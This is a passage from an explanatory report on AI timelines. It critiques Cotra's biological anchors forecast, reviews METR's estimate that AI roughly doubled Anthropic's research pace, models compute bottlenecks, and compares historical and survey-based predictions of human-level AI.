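Cotra based her rate mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, which had won a well-known image recognition contest in 2012. The best of the newer networks needed 44 times less computation, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate for TAI, because researchers can tune their methods to a fixed test of image recognition but can't yet measure progress towards TAI. She wrote that she had spent less time on this component than on the model's other three main components.

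Her caution explains only part of the error. Halving every 16 months is a gain of about 1.7-fold a year, and the simple sum still gives 2045 at that rate. Alexander thinks the study was misleading because it measured progress on an easy task where most of the good ideas had already been found. That can't be the whole explanation either, because a later Epoch AI analysis of the same kind of image recognition, which Davidson cites, found that efficiency doubled every ten months.

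Estimates of how quickly language models become more efficient long agreed fairly well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three of them. Epoch AI found that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. A 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues used the falling price of using models to estimate an improvement of about threefold a year.

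The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, gives a much higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper looked at models released from 2023 to 2025 that had reached some level of ability with less training computation than any earlier model. Across these models, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. Unlike the older estimates, this one includes improvements made after a model's initial training.

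A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods by using a huge amount of computation. Later models could match them with much less computation, which makes progress look faster than it was among the most efficient developers. The commenter expected the method to give about the same answer as earlier work if those two models were excluded.

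Catch-up progress measures how quickly the compute needed for an ability falls once some model has it, which matters for how soon smaller companies can copy a leading model. Forecasting the first TAI instead requires an estimate of how much algorithmic progress improves the leading models. The choice between these estimates greatly affects the forecast. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year until 2023 and algorithms then improved 60-fold a year, effective compute would have covered all twelve orders of magnitude by late 2026.

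Algorithms are also hard to separate from computing power. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review of past advances which found that the largest ones needed a lot of computation to develop and test. The threefold gain comes from a period when the supply of chips grew quickly, so if the review is right, the gain may not continue once that growth slows.

### Was the method sound?

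Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had rejected the whole approach in 2021. He thought the amount of computation a brain uses reveals little about how much a differently designed machine would need. He also expected new methods to change the relation between computation and ability in ways that a steady rate of algorithmic progress couldn't represent. In a dialogue in his critique, an imagined spokesman for Open Philanthropy says that Cotra's method would have pointed to around 2050 in earlier years too. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 review of the dispute, paraphrases Yudkowsky as answering that two years before the end of the world, someone would publish another such estimate putting human-level AI 30 years away, and that it would be no more informative than Cotra's.

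Karnofsky, by contrast, defended the model in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting limits. If brute-force training would probably work by some date, TAI is unlikely to come much later than that. A better idea could only bring it forward, so an early arrival wouldn't refute the forecast. But a limit on how late TAI is likely to come doesn't help anyone choose between 2030 and 2045.

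Alexander thinks events have mostly favoured Cotra over Yudkowsky on method, since AI has kept improving fairly predictably with effective compute and no new paradigm has replaced deep learning. But he credits Yudkowsky for arguing that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first, so TAI should come sooner than Cotra expected either way.

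Critics of Alexander reply that a change of the kind Yudkowsky described has already happened. Since 2024 developers have made models much more capable by letting them compute for longer before they answer, which Cotra's model doesn't include. Each main GPT model up to GPT-4 used about a hundred times as much training computation as the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4. Defenders of the model answer that longer reasoning gave a one-off gain worth perhaps two years of progress, and that it soon becomes more expensive than hiring people. Even then, an improvement that the model leaves out would have brought the date forward by about two years.

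The same critics object to averaging the hypotheses, because averaging helps only when several methods measure the same thing with independent errors, and nobody knows whether any of these methods has a connection to the answer. Alexander points out that the highest and lowest hypotheses roughly cancel, so using only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the date. That answers the worry that worms and flies distorted the result, but the whole forecast still depends on the assumption that TAI must be about the size of a brain.

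That assumption includes a guess about how far AI designs lagged behind the brain. David Schneider-Joseph objected that comparisons with kidneys and leaves would have given much the same lag in 2000 or 2040, and his objection therefore affects the main estimate too. Alexander found the point interesting and asked whether everyone had missed it. In Cotra's formula, a model ten times as large also needs more training data, so the total computation required rises by nearly two orders of magnitude. That delays the forecast date by almost five years at her growth rates, but by less than two at growth of 10.7-fold a year.

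The blogger nostalgebraist made the criticism that has held up best. He argued that the elaborate model mostly repackaged an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, since even a rerun of evolution becomes affordable if prices fall far enough. Alexander replies that the fall in prices turned out not to matter much. But nostalgebraist also mentioned in passing that the forecast for algorithms rested on a single paper about image classifiers, and that forecast contained the largest error. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, warned that Cotra had made the model overconfident by using single values for important growth rates instead of ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that most forecasters favoured by 2026.

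A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that Cotra had settled on her conclusion first. The commenter thought that if she had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date, without meaning to deceive anyone. Alexander doubts this, because the study she used was the only one of its kind available. The commenter replied that she shortened the forecast in her 2022 revision by changing several other things, so she did have room to choose. Neither can show what she would have done, but the revision shows that reasonable choices within the same model could move the median by ten years.

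With only the rate of algorithmic progress corrected, the simple sum gives 2036. Davidson's model reaches 2030 only if the compute requirement is also cut about 5,000-fold, so correcting one number doesn't vindicate the forecast. Cotra was right that effective compute would drive progress, and she identified the trends worth measuring. But her model barely constrained the date, because plausible inputs gave anything from the early 2030s to the end of the century. Nobody can check the compute requirement until someone trains a transformative AI and counts the operations it took.

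## How much AI already speeds up AI research

The forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027 depend heavily on one measurement at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) estimated how much faster Anthropic improves its models than it used to, and how much of that speedup comes from AI.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR was far from certain, and said that a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising. It interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and went through internal data on test scores, training computation, headcount and use of AI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time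 METR staff worked on the estimate from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

### What the index measures

The main public evidence is a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It comes from a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) and the ability of each AI system, so researchers can compare systems tested on different benchmarks.

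METR compared how fast the index scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. They rose 1.9 times as fast afterward, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. But a point on the index doesn't stand for a fixed amount of useful work, so this doesn't mean that the models' usefulness grows 1.9 times as fast.

The estimate also depends on the method of analysis, and METR got values from 1.1 to 2.9 when it made other choices. One choice is whether to include models that Anthropic uses but hasn't released. METR could place these on the timeline by the day most employees got access to them (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

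The ratio falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would exaggerate the later gains, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the benchmarks than its competitors do.

The index provides little information about work that is hard to grade. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration may be confined to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Anthropic's models are also approaching perfect scores on many of the benchmarks. Once every new model scores 98% on a test, the test can't show which model is better, and the slope then depends on the tests that are still hard.

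### What might have caused the acceleration

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration in AI progress. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors contributed to the first rise in late 2025. Progress is now 1.9 times its earlier rate, and 80% of that 0.9 increase is 0.72. AI would therefore be multiplying progress by about 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues used in their November forecast.

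Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information from the report and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it didn't want to help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted evidence. The report is therefore better evidence than a company's word alone, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important step.

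The public data also fit a less dramatic explanation, which is that Anthropic's progress may have sped up because its large-scale reasoning training came later than OpenAI's. In a recent addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores on the ordinary Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025. Each company's pace therefore doubled once, and the industry's best scores haven't sped up to four times the original pace. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to plausibly explain OpenAI's doubling.

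This explanation fits the lower figure for all developers. It is less convincing on timing, because Anthropic had released a reasoning model in February 2025, so the main expansion of that training would have to have come some months later. METR's claim is also more about the present pace than the break in 2025. If AI has become the cause, the pace should keep rising as the models improve, whereas if reasoning training is the cause, the pace should stay at its new level, as OpenAI's did.

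### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company will apply as models become more capable, gives it a formal reason to measure the acceleration. The policy includes a threshold for dramatically faster progress. According to Cotra, Anthropic meets it if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if the increase is plausibly due to AI.

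In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (2026) thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

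In early November Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet the threshold. After reading METR's report, Cotra thought Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, but it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The filing therefore doesn't independently confirm METR's measurement.

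### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour speed-up

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made researchers' own work much more than twice as fast.

Effective compute grows because companies use more training computation and because algorithms improve. Let s be the share of its usual growth, counted in orders of magnitude, that comes from algorithms. If total growth doubles while training computation grows as before, algorithmic progress must speed up by a factor x such that

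s × x + (1 − s) = 2, and so x = 1 + 1/s

x is 3 if algorithms supply half the usual growth and 2.5 if they supply two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes a simple formula in which labour L and experimental compute C matter equally:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ L^½ × C^½

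If C follows its old trend, L has to grow by a factor equal to the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress. Making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast therefore requires a four- to nine-fold speed-up in labour.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Hiring and growth in computing power offset the loss of easy ideas at the old pace, but holding the new pace requires AI to help more each month. Cotra therefore estimates that AI would need to speed up labour perhaps tenfold today, though she warns that the figure could be substantially higher or lower.

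Cotra compares a tenfold labour speed-up to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This would help more than having ten times the staff, because extra people get in each other's way. She doubts that Anthropic could have matched it by hiring any number of people.

The result is very sensitive to the equal weights. If labour has weight a in the formula and experimental compute has the rest, the labour speed-up needed is x^(1/a):

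| Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Labour has weight 0.7 | Labour has weight 0.5 | Labour has weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.7 | 4 | 10 |
| 2.5 times | 3.7 | 6.3 | 21 |
| 3 times | 4.8 | 9 | 39 |

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve, surprisingly close to her own figure of ten. This agreement would support her figure if staff reports were accurate.

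### Feeling faster

The twelvefold figure comes from polls on the company's Slack, in which employees clicked emoji to say how much the latest model sped up their work. METR rightly treated the polls as very loose evidence.

In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced software developers, who brought 246 tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. The developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

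Those tools are long out of date, so the trial is almost no evidence of today's speed-up. It does show that people can get even the direction of the effect wrong. The speed-up was harder to measure in a follow-up, which METR (2026) covered in its February progress report. Some developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI and left them out, which removed some of the cases where AI helped most. Others ran several agents at once, so it was hard to tell how long a single task had taken. METR therefore thought the speed-up factor of 1.04 in its later data was too low.

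The same problem can make staff reports too high. Suppose an engineer uses AI to chart past experiments in one hour, when doing it by hand would have taken ten. The engineer may sincerely report a tenfold speed-up. But without AI the engineer might never have made the chart, and if it changes no decision, it hasn't advanced the research. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that an internal staff survey provided little evidence. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

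### Tadepalli's objections

Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but had changed his mind by 22 November. He points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experimental compute, which Cotra's calculation and his own earlier one both assumed had stayed on trend. Yet a company whose researchers become more productive should give them more chips, and he thinks it would be "crazy" for Anthropic not to have done so. Using a model by Ryan Greenblatt, of the safety group Redwood Research, he estimated that if experimental compute had grown at twice its trend, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast even with no more help from AI than before.

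Tadepalli also objects to the size of the labour speed-up in Greenblatt's model, where a sevenfold speed-up makes overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. He calculates that if the sevenfold figure were right, Anthropic would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers, or lose 91% of its experimental compute, than give up its best AI models. He suspects that few people at Anthropic would accept either trade. The 98% figure fits a simple rule in which making researchers seven times as fast is equivalent to having 7² = 49 times as many of them. A company with the AI could then keep one researcher in 49, or about 2%, and do as much as its full staff did without it.

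OpenAI put a similar question to its own staff in its November report on research acceleration. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. Under the same rule, being willing to give up 40% of the staff implies that the AI speeds up labour by a factor of √(1/0.6), or about 1.3. Tadepalli estimates that a speed-up of that size makes overall progress only 10% to 12% faster. He expects the true effect to be slightly larger.

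He also points to Google DeepMind, whose public models were well behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic six months earlier. Many observers, including him, no longer counted it as a leader. Its new models, Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon, do very well on benchmarks. DeepMind's published results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like Anthropic's. If better internal models were the main source of progress, a company with weaker ones should have kept falling behind.

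### How far the objections go

The point about experimental compute exposes a gap in METR's public argument, but it doesn't show that experimental compute matters about as much as AI, as Tadepalli expects. If the two effects multiply, equal contributions to a 1.9-fold acceleration would be about 1.38 each, more than the 1.24 he gets from doubling the trend. If chips contributed 1.24, something else must supply the remaining factor of 1.53. And if Anthropic bought extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was partly responsible for the chips' contribution. Still, a company can't keep increasing the share of its computing power that goes to experiments forever, so that part of the gain would run out.

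The OpenAI survey may also understate the speed-up. It compared the best current models with GPT-5.2 rather than with working unaided, so the 1.3 figure excludes any help GPT-5.2 already gave. This matters more for judging AI's total contribution than for explaining an acceleration that began in late 2025. The median also may not reflect a few people who gain far more than the rest. OpenAI reported in September that the median member of its research organisation used over $600 of AI a day at public prices, while one in ten used more than $7,000. If that top tenth also does the most important work, the company may gain more than its typical researcher does.

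On the other hand, a question about giving up colleagues or chips makes people think about what AI is worth, whereas people asked for a multiple may remember the task that went best. Tadepalli, for example, used AI to write his review of METR's report in eight hours instead of a working week, but he didn't get that fivefold gain in the rest of his work. Both surveys rely on guesses, and 1.3 and 12 can't both be close to the truth unless the two companies are extraordinarily different. Answers to the trade question seem harder to inflate. If Cotra's calculation used a figure nearer 1.3, AI could not explain most of the doubling.

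DeepMind's recovery is weaker evidence, because a company that is behind can learn from its rivals' published models and methods, and Google has a lot of computing power. Tadepalli concedes that DeepMind's unreleased models may still be behind. Outsiders can see only the gap between public models, which also depends on what each company chooses to release.

According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, while Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR published its report. Someone who trusted the earlier outside forecasts should raise their estimate a long way towards METR's, but perhaps not all the way, because some of the evidence for such a large speedup is hidden.

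### What AI does in the laboratories

Another way to judge the speed-up is to measure how much of the research AI does. Anthropic published such an index for Claude's share of its own AI research in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into categories. One copy of Claude investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate copy rated AI's involvement on a scale from none to full autonomy.

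By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. People and AI at least collaborated on over 90% of the work, but Claude did none of it fully autonomously. These figures come from Claude's ratings of its own usefulness. Even if the 26% had become instant and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require large gains in the work that people and AI share.

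OpenAI's figures from September are similarly mixed. By mid-August, its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025, although researchers' computing power had also grown a lot. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what the agents wrote. A person had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

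Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, inferred a large speed-up from an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's staff produce. If a researcher spends half the day coding, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could at most double the output of code. An eightfold rise suggests that AI also speeds up the other work, or that coding can replace some of it. The argument assumes that the extra code isn't wasted, and others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

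A bigger gap is that none of these measures captures research taste, since an agent can write a lot of code for a pointless experiment. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's success rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

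Anthropic ran this test on its own model, and the result suggests that AI is getting better at choosing experiments. METR's capability update of 20 November suggests otherwise. According to Newsroom America, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks much longer than those in METR's earlier set, and some that require judgement. One of these was to design new evaluations, and none of the models' attempts were useful to METR's staff.

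The two results may be compatible. In Anthropic's test, Claude chose the next step in research that was already under way, whereas designing a useful evaluation requires noticing what researchers need to know but don't yet. A company could gain a lot from AI that is good only at choosing next steps, but people would still have to choose the problems.

### Whether experimental compute would stop the feedback

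If AI keeps making researchers faster, a shortage of chips for experiments might eventually stop progress from accelerating. Epoch AI reports that AI companies already spend most of their computing budget on experiments. In August, new security rules at OpenAI restricted work with its Astra model, and the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59% in a week. Researchers quickly moved other projects onto the freed chips, offsetting about 85% of the fall, which suggests that chips were in short supply.

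Cotra's formula never lets such a shortage stop progress. However few chips there are, a hundred times as much labour always makes algorithmic progress ten times as fast. A more general formula allows for a ceiling:

speed of algorithmic progress = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L and C are labour and experimental compute relative to their old trends, so with both at 1 the speed is 1. As ρ approaches zero, the formula turns into Cotra's. The further ρ falls below zero, the less well extra labour can replace missing chips. With C held at 1 and unlimited labour, the speed can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ). The last column shows how much labour would be needed to make algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast, the middle of Cotra's range:

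| ρ | Highest possible speed of algorithmic progress | Labour speed-up needed for 2.5 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no ceiling | 6.3 |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 7.7 |
| −0.4 | 5.7 times | 11 |
| −0.6 | 3.2 times | 23 |
| −1 | 2 times | impossible |

If METR is right and labour alone produced the acceleration, the last row is already wrong. But the row with a ceiling of 5.7 fits Cotra's estimate of a tenfold labour speed-up about as well as her own formula. So we can't tell from the present speed-up whether progress could become a hundred times as fast or would stop at about six times.

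Past data don't settle the value of ρ either. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used figures on staff and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour could replace compute well enough for an explosion to be possible. When they allowed for useful experiments getting larger as the leading models do, they found the opposite, with labour achieving little without more compute.

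Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That is evidence against a ceiling just above the present pace, though Anthropic redacted the details. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other obstacles shrink. But any ceiling set by computing power would rise as companies keep buying chips, and if AI halved the computation needed to answer a research question, the effect would be much like doubling the number of chips. A shortage of computing power for experiments therefore seems more likely to limit the acceleration than to stop it within months.

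### Compounding growth or a single step

More scores from Anthropic's next models will help, but not at once. Suppose the pace stays at 1.9 times the old rate. Alternatively, suppose the excess over the old rate, now 0.9, doubles every six months. The total progress, measured in years of progress at the old rate, would be:

| Time from now | Pace stays at 1.9 | Excess doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
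| Six months | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| One year | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Two years | 3.8 | 11.7 |

In the compounding case, the average slope after six months would be 2.3, well inside METR's present confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Getting a reliable answer from the index alone would probably take about a year and require new benchmarks that the models aren't already close to finishing.

Researchers would also have to track each company separately. Todd (2026) shows why in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic's about ten times. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, combined growth sped up without either company needing to grow faster than before. The industry's best scores can accelerate in the same way when a faster-improving company takes the lead. If nostalgebraist is right, the scores of other developers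 that expand reasoning training should change slope once and then follow a straight line, however much those developers use AI.

Figures on experimental compute would test Tadepalli's explanation directly. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but the company dropped that part of the project midway. A monthly breakdown since 2024 of the compute used for final training runs and for experiments would be more useful here. If experimental compute stayed close to its trend while progress doubled, most of his objection would fail.

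Companies could also run experiments on themselves by randomly assigning whole projects to teams with either the newest internal model or one from a year earlier. Both groups would get the same chips, and judges who don't know which model a team used would rate the results. Choosing the projects before the draw would avoid the problem that spoiled METR's follow-up with developers, and judging complete projects would keep quick but useless code from counting as progress. Repeating the trial with each new model would show whether the advantage keeps growing.

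The most direct measurement would be of algorithmic progress. A company could train small models with its methods from each quarter and record how much computation each model needs to reach the same score on fresh tests. If AI-driven research is compounding, the saving per quarter should keep growing, even after adjusting for the chips spent on experiments. If there was a single large gain, one quarter should stand out and later ones should fall back towards the old rate. If there was a lasting increase in pace, the savings should be larger than before but steady. METR saw Anthropic's own estimates of algorithmic progress, which are among the figures the company redacted.

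## What experts and forecasters have predicted and how earlier dates turned out

People have been predicting when machines will reach human-level ability since 1950, and we can already check some of their dates. Alan Turing gave one of the first in the paper that proposed the Turing test, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found AI research, and Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, also gave dates. Nick Bostrom's date comes from *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), written years before his work with Shulman.

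| Who and when | Prediction | Date | Stated ground | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | A computer fools questioners at least 30% of the time after five minutes | About 2000 | About 10⁹ bits of storage would be enough, and the rest was programming | About two decades late |
| Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1985 | Success of early problem-solving programs | Missed, and still not true |
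| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | 2000 | Judgement, with a vast artificial neural network in mind | Missed |
| Moravec, 1976 | Electronics match the nervous systems of intelligent animals | 1986 | Trend in electronics | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023; he would be surprised by a date before 2005 or after 2030 | Trend in computer hardware | First date missed, range open until 2030 |
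| Moravec, late 1990s | Cheap computers as powerful as a brain | 2020s | Scaling up from the retina, trend in prices | Roughly right |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Superintelligence | 2033 | Estimates of the brain's computing power, trends in hardware, progress in neuroscience | Open |
| Moravec, 1999 | A freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities | 2040 | Trend in computing power | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Exponential growth in computing and brain scanning | Open |

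Turing's prediction concerned only a short conversation, and it eventually came true. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, questioners talked for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and they took the model for the human 73% of the time. Simon's prediction covered all human work and is now 41 years overdue. Bostrom added a note in 2008 saying that he had only set out the case for superintelligence by 2033, and that all things considered he gave it less than a 50% chance.

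Moravec's later hardware forecast did well by his own measure. A $1,600 graphics card from 2022 performs about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, close to his estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the brain. But faster hardware did not supply a program that could do what a brain does. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, distinguish grind, the steady work of many engineers that produces things like faster chips, from insight, which requires a new idea. People are fairly good at predicting the results of grind but bad at predicting when an insight will come. A forecast that computers will be intelligent once they are fast enough therefore needs an argument that only grind is missing, and they found that predictors often left this out. They gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem where nobody could predict when a solution would come.

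These famous dates don't represent what most researchers thought. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* imagines ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, so a reader who collects predictions from the books will find only early dates. In 1972, Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists, and most did not expect human-level AI by 2014. Their predictions were more accurate than Simon's, but far fewer people quote them.

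### What the surveys asked

In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed people at two AI-related conferences, members of a Greek AI association, and the hundred most cited AI authors. About 170 of 550 replied. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2040 a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Among the most cited authors, the median year was 2050.

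AI Impacts then ran three larger surveys, led by Katja Grace, of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Its milestone, unaided machines outperforming people at every task, is harder to reach. It also asked about the full automation of every occupation:

| Survey | Respondents | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
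| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

To get these dates, AI Impacts asked each respondent for three points, such as the years by which the chance would be 10%, 50% and 90%. It fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The date in the table is the year when the average reaches 50%. An average of 50% could mean that most respondents think the odds are even by then, or that half are nearly sure that AI will have arrived and half are nearly sure that it won't have.

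The forecast date for AI being able to do every task hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in 2023. The obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys, but AI Impacts also recruited from six publication venues in 2023, up from two, so the respondents were a somewhat different group. The date for every occupation moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023. It is hard to think of AI news between 2016 and 2022 that should have caused such a long delay.

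Respondents were also slow to recognise what AI could already do. In 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027. A year later, when models could arguably do it, they still predicted 2025. In the preprint of the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported at least even odds that AI would reach several harder milestones by 2028. One was building a payment website from scratch, which coding agents did before then.

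Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' complaints that few people responded to the earlier surveys and that the organisers have ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. Grace replied that beliefs about AI vary a lot within AI Impacts. Her team tried to get more responses in 2023, but only about 15% of those invited took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes checks for participation bias.

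### Sixty-nine years from a change of words

The gap between 2047 and 2116 within the 2023 survey is larger than any change between surveys. For both questions, AI Impacts told respondents to consider whether machines could do the work and to ignore whether anyone would adopt them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, explains the gap partly by saying that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as ability, which is how many people would read the phrase but not what the survey asked.

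The order of the questions may be a better explanation. People who answered the occupation question had first given dates for particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Having just thought of such a job, people will probably give a late date for all jobs, while those who read "every task" without such an example may think of the tasks that AI is already learning.

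Smaller changes in how a question is asked also affect the predicted dates. AI Impacts asked some people for the year in which the chance of a milestone would reach 50%, and others for the chance within a given number of years. The second form produces later dates. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such effects can move the date for the same milestone by ten to fifteen years, about as much as forecasts shifted from 2022 to 2023.

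### The 2026 medians

When Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026, the 2023 survey was still the most recent large one. The closest thing to a replacement is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. It surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry, superforecasters and members of the public, with new questions every month. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most superforecasters earned the title by finishing a year of a US government forecasting tournament in the top 2%.

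The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the long-range dates, which come from a round held between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The milestone is a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. This standard falls between human-level AI and top-expert-dominating AI.

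The median expert gave an 80% chance that the milestone would come before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

People often quote 2050 without the assumption. Putting the 80% back in gives roughly these chances:

| Date | Chance if the milestone comes this century | Chance overall |
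|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. These figures are approximate, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people.

The question was also odd in asking when more than half of the panel would *agree* that such a system exists, which adds a forecast about opinion to a forecast about technology. Someone who expects the system in 2045, but thinks their colleagues will take three years to admit it, should answer 2048. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises LEAP for questions of this kind, though the discussion there includes the partial defence that asking about other people's views can make respondents more honest about their own. This kind of question also avoids the need for a referee.

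### How the same groups did on questions that have come due

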